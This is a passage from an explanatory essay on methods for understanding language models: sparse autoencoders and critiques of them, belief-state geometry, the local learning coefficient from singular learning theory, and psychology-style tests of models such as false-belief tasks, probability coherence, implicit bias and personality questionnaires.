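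In 2021 Olshausen, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun applied sparse coding to a transformer, using its activations in place of image patches. A sparse autoencoder does this with a small network. Its encoder computes the strength of each direction from the activations in a single step, instead of searching for the best description of each input, and its decoder adds up the directions, weighted by those strengths.

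### Three features in two units

Suppose that a layer has two units, but the model has three features to represent. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Legal text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| DNA sequence | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A researcher records the activations (−0.9, 1.73). Many combinations of the three features would produce them, exactly or nearly. With c set to 0.2, four candidates compare as follows:

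| French | Legal | DNA | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.80 | 0 | 3.80 |

The third description wins, so the autoencoder reports legal text and treats the small remainder as noise. (The penalty also shrinks strengths, and the true minimum has "legal" at about 1.85. A later design called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.)

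If all three features are equally active, they cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic proposed that real networks use this arrangement, which they called superposition, to represent far more features than they have units.

Neuroscientists had long known of single cells that respond to several unrelated things, a property they call mixed selectivity. It overlaps with superposition, but superposition is a property of a whole layer, which represents more features than it has units. In the invented network that processed "boy who dogs chase walks", both units responded to grammatical number and to progress through the sentence. Each unit had mixed selectivity, but there was no superposition because the two units represented only two quantities.

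The two fields also tend to value mixing differently. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued that prefrontal cortex cells responding to particular combinations of conditions help an animal handle complex tasks, because other cells can then read out many combinations with a simple weighted sum. Interpretability researchers mostly treat mixing as an obstacle to reading a network. Research on superposition draws less on this work than on sparse coding, which explains how one might separate the mixed features.

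### What the AI laboratories added

*Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer. Its first author was the systems biologist Trenton Bricken. A separate group published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* the same year. These early studies found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI extended it to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models.

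The laboratories mainly added scale and automation. An autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have a language model read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, write an explanation, and use it to predict where else the feature will be active. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. Researchers can also strengthen or suppress a feature and observe how the model being studied behaves.

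Olshausen and Field could compare their learned patterns with recordings from real cells. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for a language model, because nobody has an independent list of its features. They have often used the interpretability score instead, but it turned out to be a poor substitute.

### Autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random copies had interpretability scores close to those from the trained models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

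The features these autoencoders found, such as one for the word "contract", may reflect structure that was already in the input, as with the probes on random copies of BERT. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract features, whereas features in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The autoencoders' features therefore differed in a way that the interpretability score did not capture. Heap and colleagues say their result does not mean that autoencoders fail to find learned features, and they cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones.

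In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features, each a random direction, into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and configured each autoencoder with the correct values for both numbers of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well while finding less than a tenth of the true features, though how badly this affects a study depends on the autoencoder's design.

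They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. However, the version that matched ordinary autoencoders on interpretability could still move each feature's direction until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. That leaves room for a learned component of 0.6, which is large compared with the cosine of about 0.02 that is typical of two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of one of the models. An autoencoder can therefore learn a lot within that limit. The experiment shows that the usual scores change little when learning is severely restricted, but it doesn't show that the features are random.

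### Practical tasks and the defenders' reply

In 2025, several groups tested whether the features were useful. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used them as inputs for probes and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on raw activations. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that simpler methods detected concepts and steered models better than the features did, and that prompting steered models best. A Google DeepMind team found that probes built on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and said it would give work on autoencoders lower priority.

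Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that these were the wrong tasks. If a researcher already knows which concept to look for and has labeled examples, a probe trained on those examples should do better. Autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label. This reply seems right about the probing results, and it fits the reason researchers borrowed the method. But it makes the missing features a more serious problem, because a search for unexpected concepts should also find rare ones.

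In 2026 researchers still use sparse autoencoders widely, but mostly to generate hypotheses that they then have to confirm with other methods. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn partly different features, so a list of features is not a unique inventory of what a model represents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists the weak theoretical foundations of such methods among the field's open problems. The technique has also returned to neuroscience, where *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies it to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. Sparse coding made a successful prediction about vision, but researchers have yet to find an equally good test of it for language models.

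### Updating a belief

Computational mechanics began as a physical theory of how well an observer can predict a chaotic system. Adam Shai, who trained as a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, used it to work out what a transformer should represent if it predicts its training data as well as possible.

They started with data from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states, so the best it can do is to maintain a probability for each state, called its belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a source named Mess3, which has three states and emits A, B or C. These are the probabilities that it emits A and moves to a given state:

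| Current state | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose that the first token is A. The probability that the source emitted A and is now in state 1 is (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425)/3, or 0.283. For states 2 and 3, the same calculation gives 0.025 each. These add up to 0.333, the total probability of seeing A. Dividing by that total gives the new belief: 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. This is Bayes' rule, and in general the update is

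new belief = **b** **T** / (sum of the entries of **b** **T**)

where **b** is the old belief and **T** is the table for the token that appeared. The observer then repeats the step with each new token:

| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

### A fractal in the activations

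Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief after every possible sequence from Mess3 produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that the same pattern would appear in the activations of a transformer trained only to predict the next token.

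They trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers per position and used linear regression to find the plane in its activations that best matched the beliefs. The fractal appeared there and sharpened gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the pattern.

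However, in Mess3 a linear formula converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back. Finding the fractal in a transformer therefore doesn't show whether the transformer tracks hidden states or represents only its next prediction.

A second source provided a better test. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about this source, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later bits. Distances in the transformer's representation matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31). The comparison somewhat favors beliefs, because the researchers had fitted the representation to them. This time the pattern was spread over several layers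 and absent from the last one, which only has to produce the next prediction.

The shape followed from the theory, which specifies what information a perfect predictor has to keep. The theory does not require that information to be readable by linear regression, so its linear form was an empirical discovery. Someone later set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved the second task without that property.

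### From toy sources to language models

The 2024 experiments did not show that a transformer uses its beliefs, or how it updates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) works out how attention can carry out an approximate version of the update.

Another difficulty was that the joint states of several sources can outnumber a model's dimensions. Ten independent sources with three states each, for example, have 59,049 joint states. But an observer can track each source separately, which takes only 20 numbers in total. In 2026 Shai and colleagues reported that transformers track sources this way, using a nearly separate set of directions for each. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to sources that influence one another, and reports that patching in a different belief about one source steers that belief individually.

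Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models that had never trained on such sources. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models and fitted linear probes to the last 5,000 positions. At the best layer, the probes' R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. In two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about beliefs than next-token probabilities could explain. Results for a third family were mixed. For the fourth, Mess3, no linear probe could distinguish beliefs from next-token probabilities.

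The researchers also replaced the model's belief with another, and the model's predictions shifted toward those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. Together, these results are much better evidence than a probe alone. It remains unclear whether models use the extra information to predict beyond the next token. The researchers had also chosen sources that the models could learn to predict well.

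Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. Jerpelea had a language model write text while steering it along one of eight sparse-autoencoder directions, arranged in a ring so that each switch went to a neighboring direction. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But a transformer trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41 on the same test, so most of the score reflects recognizing the current direction rather than learning how directions follow one another. The evidence for the ring's order was clearer, since the true order fitted the first transformer's activations best out of 2,520 possible orders.

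*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes that had not been deliberately planted. According to the paper, a group of features can form such a shape merely by dividing up one underlying quantity. Only one candidate passed tests of both prediction and intervention.

Of the three theories, computational mechanics most clearly supplied a prediction, because researchers calculated a complicated shape in advance and could have failed to find it. So far the prediction has held mainly where researchers control the source of the data, and there is little evidence yet about the beliefs a model might form while reading a novel or a request.

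### Counting the weights that work

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory. Classical statistics assumes that different settings of a model's weights always produce different behavior. Neural networks violate this assumption because many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Jesse Hoogland of the research organization Timaeus have led much of the work applying the theory to interpretability.

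Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Imagine all the settings near a network's trained weights that raise its error by less than a small tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of these settings. In the simplest case,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that there are many ways to change the weights without doing much harm. Here are three examples with two weights, u and v:

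| Error | λ | Volume left when ε falls to 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1/16 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| u²v⁴ | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the second example, only the sum of the weights matters, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the error. The coefficient measures complexity by how tightly the data constrain the weights, rather than by how many weights there are. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains the first and third examples and introduces a way to estimate λ in a large network. A program takes small random steps around the trained weights, favoring settings with low error, and records how much the error rises on average. The estimate is that average rise multiplied by a constant.

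Watanabe's theory also suggests why learning might happen in stages. For an ideal Bayesian learner with n examples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × error + λ × ln(n)

Suppose that a simple solution has an error of 0.5 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has an error of 0.4 and a λ of 30. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores 569 and the complex one 607, so the learner ends up with the simple one, which has the lower score. With 2,000 examples, the scores are 1,076 and 1,028, so the learner switches to the complex one. This change would not look like a gradual improvement of the simple solution.

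### Stages in training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training wherever the curve of λ flattened out, then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

| Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
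| 0–900 | Predicting the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Using position, and common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant that they could identify |

Most of the stages therefore correspond to a recognizable change, and the method found them without using information about attention heads. But the researchers chose this type of model partly because earlier work had described its induction heads. A training run contains many changes, so some would fall inside almost any set of intervals. The estimate of λ also fell during the third stage, whereas it should rise under the theory's standard account of stages. Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal link has yet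 to be established, and a later version of the paper replaced "Drives" in its title with "and".

A more basic gap is that Watanabe's results concern Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by adjusting weights step by step. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treats the Bayesian learner as an idealization whose predictions researchers must check in real networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the connection to ordinary training conjectural.

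### Can anyone measure λ in a large model?

Nobody can calculate the true λ for most large networks, so researchers cannot check their estimates against it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that changing only the sampling program's settings produced different estimates for the same trained model, and concludes that researchers can compare estimates only if they keep the settings fixed. *From Global to Local* (2025) states that the standard program can give plausible but inaccurate results "without obvious warning signs".

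Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested λ against a separate measure, compressibility. If λ measures complexity, a model with a higher λ should be harder to compress. They reduced the precision of the weights in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights until the error rose by a set amount. Over long stretches of training, the relation between λ and the required precision was almost perfectly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98. This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because both quantities rise during training, and plotting the required precision against the number of training steps gave similar curves.

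Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used interventions to identify the components that Pythia-1B uses to close nested brackets, then studied how the model learns to do this. They found that the usual settings let the sampling program change each weight by several times its own size, which alters the model's predictions, so the sample no longer describes the neighborhood of the trained model. Restricting the program enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected the restriction rather than the data.

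They therefore measured how steeply the error rises around each of the model's 144 components, at 154 points in training. Changes in this steepness had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the component mattered to the task. Much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, and steepness is a much older measure that doesn't require Watanabe's theory. The result supports the general idea that components that matter more to the task are more tightly constrained, but it doesn't show that published values of λ for large models are accurate.

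Some later work uses a related quantity from physics, susceptibility, which measures how strongly a system responds to a small disturbance. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) states the underlying hypothesis that a trained system's internal structure is encoded in how its error changes when the system is altered slightly. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares tokens to cells and their susceptibilities to patterns of gene expression. The susceptibilities are measured quantities that can identify the attention heads involved in induction, but the comparison with embryos mainly adds vocabulary.

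*Patterning* (2026) offers better evidence that the theory is useful. It uses susceptibilities to choose which training examples to weight more heavily, and in a small language model this made the induction circuit form earlier or later, as intended. In a balanced-parentheses task, where a network could learn either of two algorithms with different values of λ, it selected which one the network learned by targeting that algorithm's λ. So far, singular learning theory has had more success as a tool for small models than in producing confirmed predictions about large ones.

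## Psychologists give language models laboratory tasks, 2022–2026

Sparse autoencoders, belief probes and the learning coefficient all require access to a model's activations or weights, which outside researchers don't have for many leading models. Psychologists have always had a similar difficulty with people, and around 2022 some began giving language models tasks designed for human participants. *Machine Psychology* (2023) named this approach and defined it as the study of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, using experiments modeled on those in the behavioral sciences.

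### How a task can separate two explanations

Researchers can learn about a closed system from a task when rival explanations of the system predict different results. Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, treat this as Bayesian inference. A researcher starts with a probability for each explanation and revises these probabilities after seeing the behavior, whether the system is a person, an animal or a program.

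Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model answers questions about characters' beliefs by tracking what each character knows, and a 90% chance that it relies on a pattern from published stories. On a published story, both methods would give the right answer 95% of the time, so a right answer leaves the 10% unchanged. On a new story written to break the pattern, tracking beliefs might succeed 90% of the time and relying on the pattern only 10%. A right answer is then nine times as likely if the model tracks beliefs, so it raises the researcher's estimate that the model does so from 10% to 50%.

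The starting probabilities depend on the system. Yax and Palminteri use "umwelt", a term from biology for the world as a particular animal perceives it, to describe how a language model perceives and interacts with the world. A model may have trained on a great deal of developmental psychology that a four-year-old has never read, so the same right answer can be good evidence about the child but poor evidence about the model.

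### GPT-3 takes twelve classic tests

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's model 12 well-known problems from the psychology of reasoning. In one of them, people read about Linda, who is outspoken and politically active, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. People tend to choose the second, and so did GPT-3, although it can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 answered six of the 12 problems correctly and made typically human mistakes on the other six.

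Small changes to the problems removed the resemblance. In one problem, people must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 chose the right two when the cards appeared in the usual order, A, K, 4 and 7, but not when the order was 4, 7, A and K. In another problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. GPT-3 gave a 20% probability that a cab in an accident was black, although none of the city's cabs were black.

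Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training text contained the famous problems, so they also wrote programs to generate new ones. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of six known human biases. In another task, the player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns from the payoffs. GPT-3 outperformed people but showed no sign of directed exploration, which means deliberately trying the less familiar machine. GPT-3 also failed a causal reasoning task, although it had answered all three of the classic causal problems correctly.

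### Theory of mind, 2023

The best-known dispute in machine psychology is about theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief stories. In one kind, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sam expects chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The child should say that John will look in the basket when he returns.

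In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, of Stanford University, reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that language models were getting better at such stories. The 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of the tasks and the January 2022 version 70%, while the newest model, GPT-3.5, performed about as well as nine-year-olds. Kosinski argued that either these models have a theory of mind or the tests do not measure it even in people.

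Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied within weeks. Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist, changed the stories so that the character would no longer hold the false belief, and GPT-3.5 still attributed it:

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
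| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are see-through | John thinks it is where he left it | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is where John left it | 99% |

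Ullman argued that a few such failures should count for more than many successes. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplication problems correctly but cannot multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorized the answers, and nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

Three invented rules show how different mechanisms can pass the same test. Each determines where a model says John will look for the cat after he returns and glances around the room:

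| Story | Rule: track all that John could see | Rule: check only whether John saw the move | Rule: name the first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is away during the move | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| John watches the move | Box | Box | Basket |
| John is away, but the containers are glass | Box | Basket | Basket |

All three rules pass the standard test. The rule that always names the first place fails in the story where John watches. The rule that ignores what John can see on his return fails only when the containers are glass.

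Kosinski later added controls of this kind. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the revised version of the paper, each false-belief story comes with three versions in which the character should have a true belief, and with reversed copies of all four. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly. This standard is strict, since a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would solve only 19% of the tasks if its errors were independent. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the 40 tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds had solved in earlier studies.

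Ullman also rejected the dilemma. He argued that people judge whether someone has a mind partly by what they know of the process behind the behavior, so a test can be valid for children but doubtful for a machine. That seems right. A false-belief test works for children because there are few other plausible explanations for their success, but a model's training text makes more explanations plausible.

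One such explanation is word statistics, and researchers can test how far it applies to people. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a study by Sean Trott and colleagues, who used GPT-3's probabilities to estimate how much of people's performance on a false-belief task could come from exposure to language alone. The statistics explained only part of that performance.

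### A perfect score from a bias

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with a total of 1,907 people. They used five kinds of test, from false beliefs to irony, and wrote new items in case the models had trained on the old ones. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on every test except the faux pas test, on which Llama 2, otherwise the weakest model, did better than people.

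In one of the faux pas stories, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, not realizing that Jill has just bought them. One test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not give enough information. But when the researchers changed the question to whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. It could evidently make the inference, but usually did not give it as a definite answer to the original question.

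Llama 2's high score probably came from a bias toward attributing ignorance. The right answer in this test is always that the speaker did not know, so a model that nearly always gives that answer will do very well. To test for this, the researchers wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know and versions that gave no hint either way. People and GPT-4 gave different answers to the different versions, but Llama 2 did not. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those that had none. GPT-4 could tell the stories apart, even though it failed the original test.

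### Theory of mind in newer models

The scores from 2023 are out of date. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn reported nearly perfect scores on the classic tests for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. These are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers also wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's changes. Claude got full marks on ten of them with reasoning switched on, and scored 70% on the same ten with it off.

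On the remaining four stories, no model gave a fully correct answer. Two had see-through containers, and the other two had an object on a container rather than in it. Claude's summary of its reasoning on one story described it as a "classic false belief task" and gave the usual answer, which was wrong. Claude seems to have relied on a familiar pattern, as Ullman suspected models do.

De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the four stories require a mental picture of the room. Some evidence supports this. The same models had little trouble with a transparent bag, and Ullman's original bag story says that one can see what is inside, while the story with the glass chest does not. Keller and Eisenmann cite a 2025 study in which spelling out such physical facts corrected many of the models' errors. Strachan and colleagues also tested 757 people on Ullman's changed stories, and they failed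 on half of them. Failing these stories is therefore weak evidence that a model or a person cannot reason about beliefs. Newer models may well pass.

It is harder for a model to succeed in a game by recalling a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played against programs that try to predict their opponent. In one game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

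Sohail and colleagues then fitted mathematical models of decision-making to each player's choices. In the simplest model, the player repeats whatever has paid off. In another, the player predicts the opponent's choices from past ones, and in a third, the player also anticipates how the opponent will react to the player's own choices. The third model described people best in the employee game. This method goes further than comparing scores, but it can only rank the models that the researchers thought of, and they acknowledge that different processes can produce identical choices.

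GPT-4.1, Gemini and DeepSeek all earned much more when the prompt had them predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 predicted it better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so DeepSeek's and Gemini's higher earnings can hardly have come from accurate predictions. They may have come partly from switching choices more often, which was associated with higher earnings across the groups.

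### Predicting errors from the training objective

All these tests were originally designed for people. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests tend to reveal what models share with people and miss weaknesses peculiar to models. They started from the training objective and predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is a common string, the effect Ku and colleagues use to illustrate Marr's computational level.

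The argument is Bayesian. For a model decoding a message in a simple cipher,

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second how probable the answer is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But a network that has learned the cipher only approximately will give some wrong answers a first factor above zero. Suppose the candidates are "I will stay here" and "I will star here", and "stay" is 100 times as probable as "star" in this sentence. Suppose also that the network reads the code equally well whichever answer is correct, so the first factor always favors the correct one by 9 to 1. If the correct word is "stay", the odds in favor of the right answer are 900 to 1. If it is "star", they are 9 to 100, so the right answer has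 a probability of only 8%.

McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks, and found the expected effects of the probability of the answer, the probability of the input and how common the task is. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Accuracy in the more probable case | Accuracy in the less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 97% (the answer is 30) | 17% (the answer is 29) |
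| Decoding a cipher | 51% (probable sentence) | 13% (improbable sequence) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (probable sentence) | 53% (improbable sequence) |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | 21% (probable input) | 11% (improbable input) |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |

People would also find a familiar sentence easier to decode, so the cipher results alone don't distinguish models from people. The counting results are stranger. GPT-4's 97% score doesn't mean it counted well, because a model that answered "30" for every list of about that length would score 100% when the answer was 30.

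McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others for a language model, not that models can't handle them. Later that year, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did far better on rare tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

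The length of the model's reasoning also measured difficulty, much as response times do for people. The model formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task. The sizes of these effects in a 2024 model are a poor guide to their sizes in current models. The prediction is still useful because anyone testing a new model can look for the same pattern in its errors, or in the length of its reasoning if it makes no errors.

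Properties of the training text can also predict what a model will learn. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, a blog post by a cognitive scientist working in AI, describes experiments by Stephanie Chan, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, on why language models can learn a new category from a few examples in the prompt. Most words in ordinary text are rare, but a word that appears once in a document is likely to appear there again. Because rare words are hard to memorize but tend to repeat, a model benefits from learning them from the context. Chan varied these two properties in artificial training data and found that together they were enough to produce the ability.

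### Probabilities that don't add up

Probability theory makes it possible to test a model's judgments without knowing the right answers. For any two events,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The formula works because P(A) + P(B) double-counts the cases in which both A and B happen. Suppose a model puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 60%, wind at 50%, both at 40%, and at least one at 80%. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.1 instead of zero, so at least one of the four judgments must be wrong, regardless of tomorrow's weather. The total would have been zero if the model had put the probability of at least one at 70%.

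Ku and colleagues describe how Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths gave GPT-4 tests of this kind in 2024. Its judgments departed from zero systematically, in ways that resembled people's errors. When they asked it about the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of moderate probability and less for very likely or unlikely ones, as people's do.

Zhu and Griffiths suggested an explanation that psychologists had proposed for human judgments, in which people imagine a small number of cases and pull the resulting estimate toward 50%. Different formulas can help test such an explanation. Take the consistent judgments of 60%, 50%, 40% and 70%, and move each a fifth of the way toward 50%. They become 58%, 50%, 42% and 66%, and the total is still zero because the distortions cancel. But they do not cancel in

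P(A and not B) + P(B) − P(A or B) = 0

where 20%, 50% and 70% become 26%, 50% and 66%, for a total of 0.10. The pattern of errors across formulas therefore provides more information about the cause than any single error does. It still cannot prove that GPT-4 imagines cases.

### Bias that a model denies

Chatbots usually reject stereotypes when someone asks about them directly. People often do too, so psychologists developed the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly a person sorts words when the task pairs, for example, women with careers or women with home life. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the test for language models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and had it assign one to each word in a list with words such as "salary" and "children". A model without the stereotype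 should give each name about the same share of the career words as of the home words. In a second test, the model made a decision about two people, such as which should lead a management workshop.

Eight models trained to avoid bias showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The word test alone doesn't establish that a model is biased, because its answers might reflect which associations are common in society. It also measures choices, whereas the human test measures speed, so "implicit" has a slightly different meaning. These objections apply less to the decision test, because a biased decision matters whatever its cause. Both tests show that a model's answers to direct questions about bias are a poor guide to what it does in other settings.

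### Personality questionnaires

Several studies have given models personality questionnaires, and one reported that GPT models had high levels of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. A questionnaire measures a trait indirectly, through several statements that should all reflect it. For example, a test of extraversion might use the statements "I enjoy parties" and "I prefer to be alone", each rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The second is scored in reverse, so a 4 counts as a 2. A moderately sociable person who answers 3 to both averages 3, and so does a model that answers 4 to both because it tends to agree with everything. That average describes the person reasonably well but doesn't measure how sociable the model is.

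This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Researchers check it by examining whether answers to different statements rise and fall together as they do in people. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) did this for three models and two questionnaires. The models' answers were not structured like human answers, which suggests that the questionnaires did not measure the same traits in models as in people, and that the models may not have such traits at all. *Is Machine Psychology here?* reviewed 25 studies that gave models human tests and found that the studies lacked appropriate ways to check reliability and construct validity.

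Small changes in a prompt can alter a test's result. Ullman at first reported that making the bag transparent also produced the wrong answer to a question about which snack Sam loves eating. He later discovered that the wrong answer depended on an accidental double space in the prompt. With a single space, GPT-3.5 favored the right answer. Researchers therefore need to vary the wording of a test and report how much the results change.

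### What behavior can reveal about the inside

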